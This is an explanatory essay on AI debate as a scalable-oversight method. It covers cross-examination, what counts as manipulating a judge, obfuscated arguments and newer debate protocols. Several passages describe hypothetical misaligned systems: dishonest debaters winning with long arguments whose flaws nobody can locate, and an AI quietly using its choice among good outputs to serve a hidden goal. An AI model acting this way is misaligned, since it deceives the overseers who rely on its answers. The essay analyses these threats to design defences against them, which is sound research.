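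Shifting definitions needed a different remedy. In one debate, an iceberg containing a large air bubble floated in a tub, and the question was what happened to the water level when the air escaped. The dishonest debater argued that the iceberg's displacement increased, so the water spilled over. "The iceberg" could mean the ice alone or the ice and air together. The ice alone does displace more water as it sinks, but that does not imply a spill. The water would spill if the combined displacement of the ice and air increased, but it does not. The dishonest debater could therefore defend the premise with the first meaning or the inference with the second, depending on which the honest debater attacked.

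Cross-examination makes the debater commit to one meaning of an ambiguous term. Whenever he makes a statement, the rules save a copy of him. His opponent can later question the copy, which does not know what part of the argument has since come under attack. If the copy says that "the iceberg" means only the ice, she attacks the inference, and if it says the term includes the air, she attacks the premise. If he later uses the other meaning, she can show the judge the contradiction. The judge sees only the parts of the questioning that a debater quotes, so the rest takes none of the judge's time.

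In theory, cross-examination makes debate much more powerful. It lets debaters with unlimited computing power settle every question in NEXP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check in exponential time. In practice, a debater might still give vague answers. Barnes and colleagues hoped that the honest debater could quote these answers to stop its opponent from relying on the same claim later. They also worried that training might be unstable, because a debater would have an incentive to be unpredictable to its opponent, which is a copy of it, while still agreeing with its own saved copies.

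### What counts as manipulation

All these rules assume that one answer is better and that a misleading presentation draws the judge away from it. Armstrong's deeper objection is that when people's preferences are underdefined, any summary may shift them, so an instruction not to manipulate the judge has no clear meaning until someone defines manipulation.

For example, a judge may never have decided how to weigh shorter journeys against better access for isolated districts. One transit design saves the average passenger six minutes, and another gives two isolated districts their first bus. She might approve the first design if the summary starts with journey times and the second if it starts with the districts, even if both versions contain the same facts. Neither version distorts her existing preference, because she had none on this point. Showing her every detail would avoid summarising,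 but she would not have time to read it all, and she would still have to read some details before others.

Defining manipulation as causing false beliefs would therefore exclude these cases. Neither summary leaves her with a false belief, and the judge in the prosecutor example is exactly as confident as the evidence warrants.

A definition could instead require that the judge understand how the information reached her. Kamenica (2019) defines persuasion as influencing behaviour by providing information, and considers decision-makers who know how that information was generated. If knowing this ruled out manipulation, the prosecutor would not be manipulating anyone. That is a defensible use of the word, since he hides nothing, but an AI could then double the number of approvals without improving the judge's decisions, and this would not count as manipulation. The definition would also be hard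 to apply to a system far more capable than the judge, because she may not be able to understand why it chose one summary over another.

Armstrong has proposed testing understanding with exams, which Kovařík and Carey mention as a possible check on manipulation. A presentation would count as good if it helped the judge answer more questions about the subject correctly. An exam could reveal that Alice never mentioned the 38,000 bus passengers, if the examiner thought to ask about them. But marking an exam requires correct answers, and there is none for how much the judge should care about isolated districts.

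Her own approval of the change is also a poor guide, because a judge misled by a siren world is delighted with her new insights. She could compare her reactions to many summaries, but to call one manipulative, she would need to know which of the others were fair, and the definition was supposed to establish that. The comparison can still be useful. If accurate summaries lead her to opposite verdicts, she learns that her values do not yet determine an answer, and she can put off any decision that would be hard to reverse.

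### Removing the freedom to choose

*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) shows that debaters can still be free to choose among true arguments even when the verdict is correct. One possible defence is to prevent an AI from using this freedom for its own purposes. This would not require first deciding which uses are manipulative.

Pfau and Irving propose a way to do this in *Unexploitable search*, a post on work at UK AISI. They consider tasks with many acceptable solutions, such as writing code or giving research advice. A misaligned system could do well on every task and still use its choice among good solutions to advance a hidden goal. For example, it might give sound advice about experiments but systematically omit something the researchers had overlooked. No single answer would do much damage, but the omissions could add up.

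Their defence is a zero-sum game:

1. Bob secretly chooses a rule that labels some possible outputs "evil".
2. Alice, who does not know the rule, produces an output.
3. If the rule does not label her output evil, Alice wins.
4. If it does, Bob wins only if he can produce an output that scores about as well and is not evil by the same rule.

The designs Bob labels evil don't have to be evil. If Alice keeps favouring designs that benefit a particular contractor, Bob can label those designs evil and produce an equally good one that uses a different contractor. Her best defence is to choose evenly among all the high-scoring designs, which is what she ends up doing with unlimited computing power. If one in a hundred high-scoring designs serves her hidden goal, she will then produce it only one time in a hundred.

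Pfau and Irving assume that near every bad output there is a good one with a similar score, but not that bad outputs are rare. This would be true if each bad output were a good design with a small flaw added. Choosing uniformly at random among outputs with similar scores then gives a good one at least half the time. This is a weak guarantee for any one decision, but it makes long schemes difficult. If each output independently has a 50% chance of being bad, a plan that needs ten bad outputs in a row will succeed about once in a thousand attempts.

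Rewarding variety would not work as well, because a system writing code could vary the names of its variables and keep the same security hole. Pfau and Irving suggest that Bob could define his category with a short written prompt. Alice would then only need to vary her work in ways a short description can capture, and they hope these include every way that matters for safety.

One commenter objected that Bob could also label all the harmless outputs evil, which would force an Alice who otherwise always behaves well to produce harmful outputs some of the time. The reply was that harmful outputs should be a small minority of those that score well, so an even choice would rarely include them. That may be true of ordinary coding tasks, but the guarantee of one half rests on a weaker assumption. The commenter preferred to penalise the system for departing from what a human would have written.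 This would discourage strange outputs directly, but it would require a steady supply of human examples and, according to the reply, could limit the system to human ability.

The game could in principle be applied to the summaries a judge reads. If Alice had to choose evenly among accurate summaries of a plan, the judge's unsettled preferences would still shift, much as they would for someone who happens to hear about the isolated districts first, but Alice could not choose the direction. The game would not protect the judge if Alice and Bob wanted the same thing, since Bob could avoid labelling the summaries that served their shared goal. Pfau and Irving also leave open whether the game still works when the players' computing power is limited.

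## Obfuscated arguments: flaws that neither side can find

In the prime-counting debate, Bob always challenged the half of the range that Alice had miscounted. He could do this because Irving and colleagues gave their debaters unlimited computing power. The fastest method they cite for counting the primes of up to n binary digits takes roughly 2^(n/2) steps, or about 10³⁰ steps for 200 digits. A real debater who could not do the count would have to guess which half was wrong, and if he chose the other half, he would spend the rest of the debate attacking a true claim.

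An obfuscated argument exploits this weakness. It is a long argument for a false conclusion whose few flawed steps neither debater can locate. Barnes and Christiano described the problem in 2020, after meeting it in debates between people. In their account, such an argument has four features:

1. Both debaters know that the conclusion is wrong.
2. A small number of flawed steps is enough to make the argument invalid.
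3. The argument is so large that a simple search is unlikely to find a flaw.
4. Neither debater knows where the flaws are, so the honest one can say only that each step has a small chance of being wrong.

The problem also depends on what the judge can infer when a search for flaws finds nothing. An honest debater with a long argument wants to say that her opponent would have found a flaw if there were one. Obfuscation works only if she cannot convince the judge of this. The claim may be false, she may not know whether it is true, or she may know it only from experience with many similar problems, which she cannot show the judge.

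Barnes told Filan that the original debate paper had already recognised that the best play might be too hard to compute. She and Christiano added the observation that people debating in ordinary language can often create such situations, and that the result looks much like honest play.

### Why honest arguments look the same

Suppose Alice gives a thousand-step argument that a new tram line will relieve traffic, and Bob replies that it contains a mistake somewhere but he can't say where. Bob may have good evidence that traffic will get worse but be unable to trace the error, or Alice's argument may be sound and Bob may be bluffing. Either way, the judge hears Alice say that a flaw is unlikely enough to trust the argument and Bob say that one is likely enough to reject it. If she checks a step herself, she will almost certainly find it correct even if the argument is obfuscated.

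No simple rule for the judge solves this problem. Under the rules that Barnes and colleagues used in 2019, an argument stood if the opponent could not show a flaw in it, so a dishonest debater could win with a very long, slightly flawed argument. If the judge instead rejects every argument that an opponent calls flawed, honest debaters can no longer win with long arguments. The judge could declare a draw, but Buhl and colleagues describe obfuscated arguments as a way for a dishonest debater to force one. Barnes told Filan that she worried about forced draws as much as about dishonest wins, because a protocol that keeps producing draws is unusable.

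Barnes and Christiano illustrate the symmetry with RSA-2048, a number with 617 decimal digits. It is the product of two large primes that are extremely hard to find, although a computer can quickly establish that the number is not prime. The debate is about whether it has any prime factors smaller than itself. Bob says it does. He runs a test that identifies non-prime numbers without finding their factors, and offers a proof that the test works. The proof consists of a lemma and an argument that the lemma implies the test is reliable.

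Alice says that there are no such factors. She picks a number X and claims that there is no prime factor below X and none above it. At least one of these claims is false, but Bob does not know which. He could find a factor by halving the range about 2,000 times if he could always tell which half contained one, but nobody knows how to do this. Alice can then make the same complaint about his proof, saying that it contains a mistake but that she can't tell whether it is in the lemma or in the step that follows from it. If they split their arguments further, they will always arrive at some claim that one of them calls certain and the other calls very probable.

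Barnes and Christiano don't believe that this example would defeat debate in practice, because the two arguments look so different. Bob can explain that a mistake in his proof would be much easier to find than a factor of RSA-2048. Alice's failure to find a mistake is therefore evidence that his proof is sound, while his failure to find a factor is no evidence for her claim. The judge could also refuse to hear arguments that depend on a notoriously hard problem. She could probably even check every step of Bob's proof herself, since Barnes told Filan that it is not very long. The worry is about arguments with the same structure but without such obvious differences. Failing to find mistakes is not always reassuring, since people have sometimes believed incorrect proofs for years.

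### One false claim in 1,024

Barnes and Christiano also give an example from propositional logic in which a tree of claims can keep growing while only one claim at its tips is false. In logic, A ⇒ F means "if A, then F", and it is false only when A is true and F is false. Suppose F is false and Alice supports it with two claims, A and A ⇒ F, where A is as likely to be true as false. If A is true, then A ⇒ F is false, and otherwise A is false, so exactly one of the two claims is false.

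Each of these claims can rest on two more, which involve further uncertain statements B and C. The claim A follows from B ⇒ A together with (B ⇒ A) ⇒ A, and A ⇒ F splits in the same way using C. Only one of the resulting four claims is false, and which one it is depends on A, B and C:

| Facts | The only false claim |
|---|---|
| A is false, B is true | B ⇒ A |
| A is false, B is false | (B ⇒ A) ⇒ A |
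| A is true, C is true | C ⇒ (A ⇒ F) |
| A is true, C is false | (C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)) ⇒ (A ⇒ F) |

At every level, each true claim again splits into two true claims, and the false claim splits into one true and one false. After ten levels there are 1,024 claims. Only one is false, so each is about 99.9 per cent likely to be true, although the conclusion they support is certainly false. To find the false claim, Bob would have to know whether ten uncertain statements were true. If he doesn't, he can do no better than guess at random. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) says the same of obfuscated arguments in general.

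If the judge checks 20 of the 1,024 claims at random, her chance of finding the false one is 20/1,024, or about 2 per cent. For an even chance she would have to check 512. She also learns little if all 20 are correct. If she began by thinking the argument was equally likely to be sound or obfuscated, her confidence that it is sound would rise only from 50 per cent to about 50.5 per cent.

The odds are this poor because a single error overturns the conclusion. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a more realistic example, in which Alice says that 50 of the 99 published papers on a question support her. She loses her majority if even one of the 50 is wrong, so Bob has to check them all. Random checks are far more useful when a few errors would not change the conclusion. If the conclusion in the earlier example failed only when 100 of the 1,024 claims were false,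 20 checks would find a false claim about 87 per cent of the time.

Barnes and Christiano conclude that a judge can trust an argument only if random checking would expose it if it were flawed, either because it is short or because it fails only when many of its steps are wrong. They believe many important decisions cannot be justified by either kind of argument.

### The physics debates

The problem arose when Barnes and colleagues ran debates about physics at OpenAI. They took their questions from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that require careful reasoning but little mathematics. Two people who knew more physics than the judge debated each question, one defending the right answer and the other a wrong one. The team wanted judges to choose correctly more than 90 per cent of the time after reading for at most ten minutes.

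Some of the judges were paid online workers, and many of their verdicts were poor, partly because they did not pay attention. The team therefore introduced a screening test, which required judges to answer all five critical reasoning questions correctly and get at least one easy physics question wrong. This selected people who could follow an argument but did not already know the subject. But better judges could not have solved the problem of obfuscation, because the experts in the debate did not know where the flaw was either.

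The team's account of the 2019 debates already mentions arguments too "big" for either debater to understand. Barnes and Christiano later laid out examples for three of the puzzles (an iceberg, a circular train track and a ball on a string) as trees of claims. They saw no easy way to find the flaw in any of these arguments without going through every claim. At the early branches, it was unclear even which half of the tree contained the mistake. As far as they could tell, someone could construct an argument like this for every physics question they had studied.

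Honest arguments had some of the same features. One had about 30 claims when less than half of it had been written out. At the ends of its branches, the largest disagreement between the debaters was between near certainty and 96 per cent confidence. To side with the honest debater, the judge often had to be at least 99 per cent sure of a claim, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable to expect. These small differences add up over a long argument. If 60 independent steps are each 99 per cent likely to be right, the chance that they are all right is only 55 per cent. If each step is 96 per cent likely to be right, the chance is 9 per cent.

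There is little evidence that people can reliably construct obfuscated arguments. Barnes told Filan that the team had not robustly shown this by experiment. They had written a number of such arguments, looked them over, and concluded that someone who practised could become good at it. When a reader asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaws, the answer was that nobody had tested this systematically, so there is no figure for how often an expert would miss the flaw or a judge would accept the conclusion. Obfuscation also appeared in free-form debates, but it was less clear how much it helped the dishonest side there, which could also use ambiguity or change the subject.

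*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives these debates more weight, noting that obfuscation "emerged naturally" and suggesting that debaters are likely to drift towards it in some settings. The debates show that people can come across the tactic while trying to win, but the team that ran them was deliberately looking for ways to break its own rules and used a small set of questions from one subject. The results also do not put an upper limit on the danger, because an AI system might be much better than a person at inventing such arguments.

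### From NEXP to MA

In theory, debate can settle any question in PSPACE, and cross-examination extends this to NEXP, where checking a solution may take exponential time. Both results assume debaters with unlimited computing power, so the honest debater can always find the flaw in the other's argument.

Barnes and Christiano did not expect real debaters to have unlimited computing power, but they had hoped that an AI system's own concepts would let it navigate an argument far too long to write out and show the judge only the parts that mattered. They came to think this was too optimistic. If the debaters can do only a polynomial amount of computation, the judge can trust conclusions only about problems in MA (Merlin–Arthur), the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time using random choices, with a small risk of error.

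For the judge, this means someone has to be able to write down the whole argument. One reader proposed that each debater first write out a full case in language the judge could understand, so that the other could quote a contradiction or an unsupported sentence from it. The reply was that this was close to how debates might run in practice, but would work only when the full argument was short enough to write. The PSPACE result was supposed to let debate settle questions whose arguments were exponentially long.

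*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) describes how a dishonest debater can produce an argument in polynomial time that an honest one would need exponential time to refute. When that happens, the debate proposal's central claim, that lying is harder than refuting a lie, is false.

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a 2024 post, explains how obfuscation can also remove the benefit of debate on a smaller scale. Suppose an AI system solves a problem in 1,000 steps that no person can judge directly, and each of these expands into 1,000 steps that a person can judge. The full argument has a million steps. If Bob knows which of the first thousand is wrong, Alice has to expand only that one, and the debate covers about 2,000 steps. If neither of them knows, Bob may have to go through all thousand expansions, and the debate then saves no work compared with giving the judge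 the full argument.

Debate with limited debaters is still useful. A judge may be able to verify arguments that she could never have understood without help, but Barnes and Christiano expect that these arguments will have to be small compared with the computation used to train the system. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) also warns against the "tempting" inference from the original theorem that a human could supervise models that solve problems in PSPACE, and argues that research on scalable oversight should centre on learning.

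### Telling the two kinds of argument apart

A judge could learn to reject obfuscated arguments if they had some distinctive feature. Barnes and Christiano considered two candidates. The first is that an obfuscated argument does not reflect how the debater actually reached her conclusion. But an honest debater's argument may not either. She may have relied on intuition or a convenient shortcut, and in the debate she has to justify the shortcut or do without it. The second is that obfuscated arguments are long and complicated, and depend on every step being right. Honest arguments can be too, as the physics debates showed.

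A reader suggested that the honest debater could start a second debate about whether her opponent's argument was of this suspicious kind. The reply was that this was the obvious next step but probably would not be enough, because an expert's reasons for suspicion may be hard to defend. Barnes told Filan that in mechanics she might distrust an argument about forces because arguments about energy are generally simpler, but that in quantum physics she would have no idea which ways of arguing were reasonable. The judge knows less than the debaters in every subject, so an obfuscated argument can still succeed when an expert finds it suspicious but cannot explain why to the judge.

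Another idea is to test whether Alice can do what her argument implies she can. In the factoring example, Bob secretly picks two primes, multiplies them, and gives the product to a copy of Alice that has not seen the debate. If the copy claims there is no factor in a range where Bob knows there is one, he can prove it wrong. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* calls such a problem a trapdoor instance. The test requires Bob to make problems whose answers he secretly knows and that Alice cannot distinguish from those in the real debate.

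This is not always possible. The post gives a counterexample based on a cryptographic hash function, which scrambles its input so thoroughly that nobody can efficiently find an input that produces a required output. Finding even one solved puzzle of the right form is then hard, so Bob cannot prepare a trap. A reader also objected that the copy of Alice could say it didn't know. The reply was that repeated answers like this would be evidence that Alice could not answer the original question either, but only if the problems were similarly difficult. It added that the researchers did not know how to define this similarity usefully.

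Serious obfuscation may also be rare. One reader of the 2024 post noted that a liar has to spread the chance of error thinly over many claims without contradicting herself, and hoped that this would be feasible only in circumstances people could recognise. The reply distinguished factoring from more ordinary cases. If Alice has spent an hour looking for the best bus route, she may know that a longer search would probably find a better one. Bob can expose this if he gets more time than she had. With factoring, there is nothing between knowing no factor and finding one, so a little more time doesn't help him. If gaps this wide occur only in problems with some special structure, a protocol might be able to exploit that structure, but nobody has shown that they are limited to such problems.

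### Knowledge that an expert cannot demonstrate

Barnes and Christiano work from the hypothesis that there are broadly two ways to know something. One is to reason step by step, as in a proof or a calculation. The other is to learn from data and generalise, as people do when they recognise a pattern. Debate is designed to check the first kind of knowledge, but the second kind may have no particular step to check.

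For example, an experienced planner might look at a proposed bus route and be 90 per cent sure that it will run late, because hundreds of similar routes have. Barnes and Christiano argue that experts are justified in such confidence much more often than they can write down, in a reasonable time, a step-by-step argument that would justify it to a layperson. The planner can reason briefly because she uses concepts that she trusts from experience. To convince a layperson, she would have to reconstruct her reasoning without them. The result would be much longer, and her expertise might no longer help her notice a mistake in it. Even if she found an argument close enough to her own thinking that she would notice any mistake, she might be unable to convince the judge that she would.

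AI systems have the same difficulty with rules of thumb learned in training. As Barnes described it to Filan, a system defending such a rule in a debate would have to state how well the rule had worked on each half of its training data. The opponent would challenge whichever figure was wrong, and they would divide that half again, as Alice and Bob did with the primes. But a reasonably efficient system does not remember how well each rule worked on each example, so neither debater could say which half contained the error, even if the rule was excellent.

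Barnes saw some reason for hope. Debate rewards systems that can explain their reasoning convincingly, so training might make them more aware than people are of why they believe things. This awareness would help if a system had a short explanation for a belief but had lost track of it, though it would help much less if the only reason for the belief was that a pattern had held across millions of examples.

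Barnes and Christiano therefore thought that debate would need something more, such as a restricted class of arguments in which debaters reliably find the flaws, or grounds to trust what a model has learned from data without verifying each conclusion through debate. Barnes told Filan that Christiano was pursuing the second approach, which he called "imitative generalisation". Changing the rules of debate had dealt with ambiguity and evasion, but she thought it would not be enough for knowledge that a model learns from data.

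The gap matters most when the judge must decide whether to approve a plan. Bob may recognise from experience that the plan will end badly, but if Alice defends it with a thousand plausible steps, his only honest reply may be that at least one of them is probably wrong.

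## Debate rules designed to prevent obfuscated arguments

Bob loses to an obfuscated argument because the rules require him to point to a flaw that he cannot find. Theorists have since changed what he has to do and proved a theorem about each new set of rules, but each theorem holds only for questions with a particular structure.

### Doubly-efficient debate

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* requires one debater, Alice, to write out her whole argument. In the simplest version, she lists every step of the computation that leads to her answer, the other debater, Bob, names one step he thinks is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. If a person can judge each step and Bob has time to go through them all, he will find any flaw. The debate is called doubly efficient because the judge makes a fixed number of judgments however long the argument is, and the honest debater needs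 only slightly more computation than it takes to solve the problem, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power.

People do not always agree with one another, so the main version treats human judgment as random. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether caffeine helps students learn and gives Alice a plan for reviewing the literature. One instruction is to leave out studies with clear methodological flaws. Whether a flaw is clear is a matter of opinion. At each such step:

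1. Alice states the probability that a person would say yes.
2. Each debater supplies a random number, and the two numbers together determine whether the step counts as a yes, with the probability Alice stated. Neither debater can steer the result if the other's number is truly random.
3. Bob accepts the step or stops the debate.
4. If he stops it, the judge collects many human answers to that one question. Alice loses if the share of yes answers is too far from her figure.

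If Bob never stops the debate, the result of the last step stands. Suppose Alice says a person would have a 3/4 chance of finding a clear flaw in a particular study. If Bob objects and only half of the people asked find one, he wins.

Alice's figures need only be approximately right, but small errors can add up over a long argument. The theorem therefore limits how much they matter. Let P be the probability that the whole procedure ends in a yes when people answer as they really do, and P′ the probability when they answer slightly differently. The procedure is K-Lipschitz if

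|P − P′| < K × (the largest change in the probability of any single answer)

Suppose a conclusion requires 1,000 yes answers in a row. If people would say yes every time, P is 1. If they would say yes 99.9 per cent of the time, P falls to about 0.37. Lowering the probability of each yes by 0.001 therefore lowers P by about 0.63, so K is more than 600. If the conclusion requires only a majority of the 1,000 answers, and people say yes two-thirds of the time, the same change makes almost no difference to P.

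The number of human judgments grows as K², because the judge has to detect errors of about 1/K in Alice's probabilities, and detecting an error half as large takes four times as many samples. The side that is right then wins at least 60% of the time, and the judge can raise this by repeating the debate and taking the majority verdict. With the constants in the published protocol, the judge would need about 20 million judgments even for K = 1, so the theorem shows how the number of judgments grows but does not make that number practical.

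K can be as large as the number of steps, T, and the savings disappear once K reaches about √T. This is a problem for the paper's motivating example, a language model that drafts laws and contracts, where misplaced commas have cost companies and governments millions. If people disagree about individual clauses and one bad clause spoils the whole contract, K is close to the number of clauses.

A more serious limit is that Alice has to carry out all T steps in a form that people could judge, and an honest Bob has to be able to check them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare this to making a programmer document how and why every piece of her code works, thoroughly enough to answer any objection in advance. The theorem therefore does not help with arguments too long to write out, which the original debate proposal was meant to settle.

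### Prover-estimator debate

In 2025, Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed a way to return to following a single path through a large argument without requiring Bob, the estimator, to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, splits the claim into parts and chooses which part to pursue. Bob only has to say how probable each part is.

1. Alice answers the question yes or no, and Bob states the probability that the answer is yes. Alice gets a small reward, which is larger on average the more Bob's estimate agrees with her answer.
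2. Alice says whether Bob's estimate is too high, too low or about right. She then splits the claim into sub-claims.
3. Bob gives a probability for every combination of true and false sub-claims.
4. A random draw from Bob's probabilities determines which sub-claims count as true for the moment, and the debaters work out whether the original claim would then hold. Alice gains if the result differs from Bob's earlier estimate in the direction she named, and loses if it differs in the other direction.
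5. Alice chooses one sub-claim, and the next round is about Bob's estimate for it.
6. In the last round, a human judges the remaining claim. Alice gains or loses according to how far Bob's estimate was from the verdict and whether she named the right direction.

Whatever Alice gains, Bob loses. The stakes also rise from round to round, for a reason that depends on stability.

Suppose Alice claims that a new tram line will relieve traffic and supports this with three sub-claims, all of which must hold. One sub-claim is false, and so is the conclusion, but neither debater knows which sub-claim it is. Under the original rules, Bob would have to attack one of the three, and he would pick a true one two times out of three. Under the new rules, he can give the conclusion a probability of 0 and say that exactly one sub-claim is false, with each equally likely to be the false one. Each sub-claim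 therefore has a probability of 2/3.

Alice cannot exploit these estimates. They are consistent, because one sub-claim fails in every combination Bob considers possible, and the conclusion fails with it. If she picks a sub-claim and says that 2/3 is too low, the judge will find it true two times out of three, and Alice will gain 1/3. Otherwise she will lose 2/3. On average she gets

2/3 × 1/3 − 1/3 × 2/3 = 0

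She also breaks even if she says 2/3 is too high. To profit, she would have to know more than Bob about where the flaw is.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can always produce estimates that Alice cannot tell from the truth on average, using a computation that may call on Alice's own abilities at every step. With d rounds of splitting, Alice's expected score against this Bob is at most

P(Alice's answer is right) / ρ^(d+1) + η

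Here ρ is a number the designers choose when they set the stakes, and η is a small advantage that Bob can reduce by computing more. Alice therefore does better by answering correctly more often. The bound holds even if she splits the question into sub-claims that nobody can settle.

### Where stability enters

Bob can also use his freedom to express doubt to attack a sound argument. Suppose all three sub-claims about the tram line are true and Alice knows it, but Bob gives the same estimates as before. He is completely wrong about the conclusion but wrong by only 1/3 about each sub-claim. Alice picks one, the judge confirms it, and Alice gains 1/3.

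Now suppose any two of the three sub-claims would establish the conclusion. To keep its probability at 0, Bob must say that at least two sub-claims are false in every possible case. He must then give at least one of the three a probability of 1/3 or less. Alice picks that one and gains at least 2/3.

Stability measures this difference. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each sub-claim has at most probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most probability ρε of being wrong, however the errors are correlated. The argument that needs all three sub-claims has ρ = 3, and the one that needs any two has ρ = 1.5.

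The designers have to choose ρ before the debate. It sets Alice's first reward, which is worth up to 1/ρ^(d+1), and the stakes then grow by a factor of ρ each round. With ρ = 1.5 and one round of splitting, the first reward is 4/9. Bob avoids losing this amount if he denies a true conclusion. If any two of the three sub-claims are enough to establish the conclusion, he loses at least 2/3 later by denying it, so he does better to tell the truth. He does better to lie if all three are needed, because he then loses only 1/3.

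The designers could allow for the weaker argument by choosing ρ = 3. The first reward would then be 1/9, and lying would no longer pay. But allowing for sensitive arguments becomes expensive in a deep debate. The following figures assume that each claim splits into three at every one of ten levels:

| | All three sub-claims needed | Any two are enough |
|---|---|---|
| ρ | 3 | 1.5 |
| Claims at the bottom of the tree | 59,049 | 59,049 |
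| Smallest final error behind a completely wrong estimate at the top | 1/59,049 | about 1/58 |

Brown-Cohen and colleagues estimate that training needs on the order of ρ^d debates to get a useful signal. This is far fewer than the number of claims at the bottom of the stable argument, but no fewer than the number at the bottom of the unstable one.

An honest Alice needs to find only one stable argument, even if every other way of making her case is unstable. She must also know the answer to every sub-claim she might have to defend. If she meets both conditions, she scores at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average whatever Bob does. Without stability, Bob can still defeat false arguments, but he can also defeat some true ones, so the judge loses useful answers but does not have to accept bad ones.

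The first version of the theorem was wrong because it defined stability using conditional probabilities, which depend on the truth of the other sub-claims. Chen, Li and Xun found and corrected the error. The 2026 revision, which lists them as co-authors, uses the probability of each sub-claim on its own.

### An instance-optimal protocol

Li and colleagues designed simpler rules for the same stable questions. Bob again chooses which sub-claim to attack, but at random, so he doesn't need to know where the flaw is.

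1. Alice answers the question.
2. She splits the current claim into sub-claims and says which of them are true. If her answers do not imply the claim, she loses.
3. Bob calculates how sensitive the conclusion is to errors in her answers. If the result is above an agreed limit ρ, Alice loses immediately.
4. Otherwise, Bob picks a sub-claim at random, favouring those that matter most to the conclusion, and the debate continues with that one.
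5. At the bottom, the judge answers the last question herself. Alice loses if her answer was different.

Suppose the tram line will relieve traffic if the city can afford to run it often and at least two of three traffic models predict fewer cars. Alice says that the city can afford it and that all three models predict fewer cars. If her conclusion is false, she must be wrong about the money or about at least two models. Bob gives each sub-claim a weight, keeping the total as small as possible, so that the weights of the false sub-claims add up to at least 1 in every such case. The money gets 1 and each model gets 1/2, and the total, 2.5, is the argument's sensitivity. Bob then picks one sub-claim to check, choosing the money with probability 1/2.5, or 40 per cent, and each model with probability 20 per cent. Even though he knows nothing about trams, he has at least a 40 per cent chance of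 picking a false sub-claim if Alice's conclusion is false.

The same number, ρ, describes stability in prover-estimator debate, where it measures how well small errors in the sub-claims can hide a false conclusion. In this protocol, it measures how thinly Bob has to spread his checks to cover every set of errors that would make the conclusion false. These two quantities are the solutions to dual linear programs, so they are always equal, and the two protocols therefore cover the same class of questions. Their shared value is called fractional block sensitivity.

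If Alice's answer is false, a debate with d levels exposes her with probability at least

1 / ρ^d

Repeating the debate raises this chance. If any two of three sub-claims are enough to establish the claim above them at each of ten levels, Bob needs about 170 debates to have a 95 per cent chance of catching a false answer. If all three are required, he needs about 177,000, which is three times the number of claims at the bottom of the tree.

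Li and colleagues' protocol also gives a stronger guarantee than prover-estimator debate, in which Bob tailors his estimates to one particular Alice and may need new ones if she changes her strategy. The solution to prover-estimator debate is a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one player commits to a strategy and the other then finds the best response. In the new protocol, honesty is a dominant strategy, meaning that it works whatever the other side does. An honest Alice with a suitable argument always wins, and Bob's random choice has the same minimum chance of exposing any liar. The new guarantee also applies to each question separately, not just to an average over many questions, which matters to a judge who has to approve one particular plan.

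"Instance optimal" means that no other protocol could do substantially better on a given argument, even one designed specifically for it. Suppose that every step of an argument has a sensitivity of at least ρ. Li and colleagues prove that anyone who wants to reach the right verdict with probability at least 1 − ε must obtain at least

(1 − 2ε) × ρ^d

human judgments. For the unstable ten-level argument and a 10 per cent error rate, this is about 47,000. With fewer, there is always some set of answers that the checker rarely looks at and that would reverse the conclusion. The count includes judgments that Bob predicts for himself, so the result is compatible with doubly-efficient debate, where the judge asks very little but Bob goes through the whole argument.

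The proof treats human judgment as a black box, which can be studied only by asking questions and seeing the answers. It also assumes that all the questions at the bottom are different. Some famous results about interactive proofs, in which a weak verifier questions a powerful prover, avoid such limits by using the code of the computation they check. Li and colleagues think it implausible that anyone could read the code of human judgment this way. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) removes the need for a second debater if the computation tolerates errors in a small fraction of the human answers, which is a special case of stability, or if those answers follow a simple algebraic formula. It would be surprising if human opinions about a transit plan followed such a formula.

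### Deliberation with one AI system

People who use AI usually have only one system to question. In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) ask when such a conversation can justify accepting the system's answer. The arrangement resembles consultancy, except that only checks count as evidence, not persuasive answers. Each check must have a known chance of exposing a false claim, whatever the system replies.

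In their example, a language model proposes a conference schedule and claims that it has no conflicts. The organiser first lists every requirement, such as that a speaker's two sessions must not overlap. She draws one at random, asks the model for the relevant entries, and compares them with the original records. One failed check is enough to reject the claim. Each passed check multiplies her evidence, which starts at 1, by

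1 / (1 − c(1 − q))

where q is the highest probability that a false claim passes a correctly performed check, and c is the lowest probability that she performs the check correctly. She accepts the claim when her evidence reaches 1/δ, and rejects it if she runs out of time first. Zhang and colleagues prove that she will then accept a false claim with probability at most δ. The reasoning is like that for a gambler who starts with £1 in a game that is fair or worse. His chance of ever reaching £20 is at most one in 20.

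Suppose there are 100 requirements, the organiser performs 99 per cent of her checks correctly, and she wants δ to be 5 per cent. If the schedule has a single conflict, a random check has only about a one in 100 chance of finding it, so she needs 302 passed checks. That is enough effort to check the whole list three times. If every possible mistake broke at least a quarter of the requirements, as using the wrong time zone might, 11 checks would be enough.

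Extra checks also make it harder for a true claim to succeed, because she may make a mistake in any of them. If the model always answers adequately, her chance of accepting a correct schedule is at least 0.99¹¹, or about 90 per cent, with 11 checks, but this guarantee falls to about 5 per cent with 302.

She can still ask about entries that look suspicious, provided that she also makes random checks at a rate she fixed in advance and counts only the random checks' guaranteed chance of finding an error. Someone has to supply q and c for each task. Zhang and colleagues take these figures as given, and their simulations used a second language model in place of the person, so they did not measure how reliably people perform such checks. The guarantee also covers only the requirements on the organiser's list, and the builder of a siren world would put the harm outside that list.

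### Whether real questions are stable

Brown-Cohen and colleagues argue that stability is a natural requirement when people make uncertain judgments, because a conclusion that depends on many such judgments all being exactly right deserves suspicion anyway. Their example is a drug that two-thirds of published studies find effective. The majority would survive even if a sixth of all the studies were seriously flawed, and the argument has ρ = 4. Similarly, a programmer can support a claim about her code with many overlapping tests, so that the claim doesn't depend on any single test.

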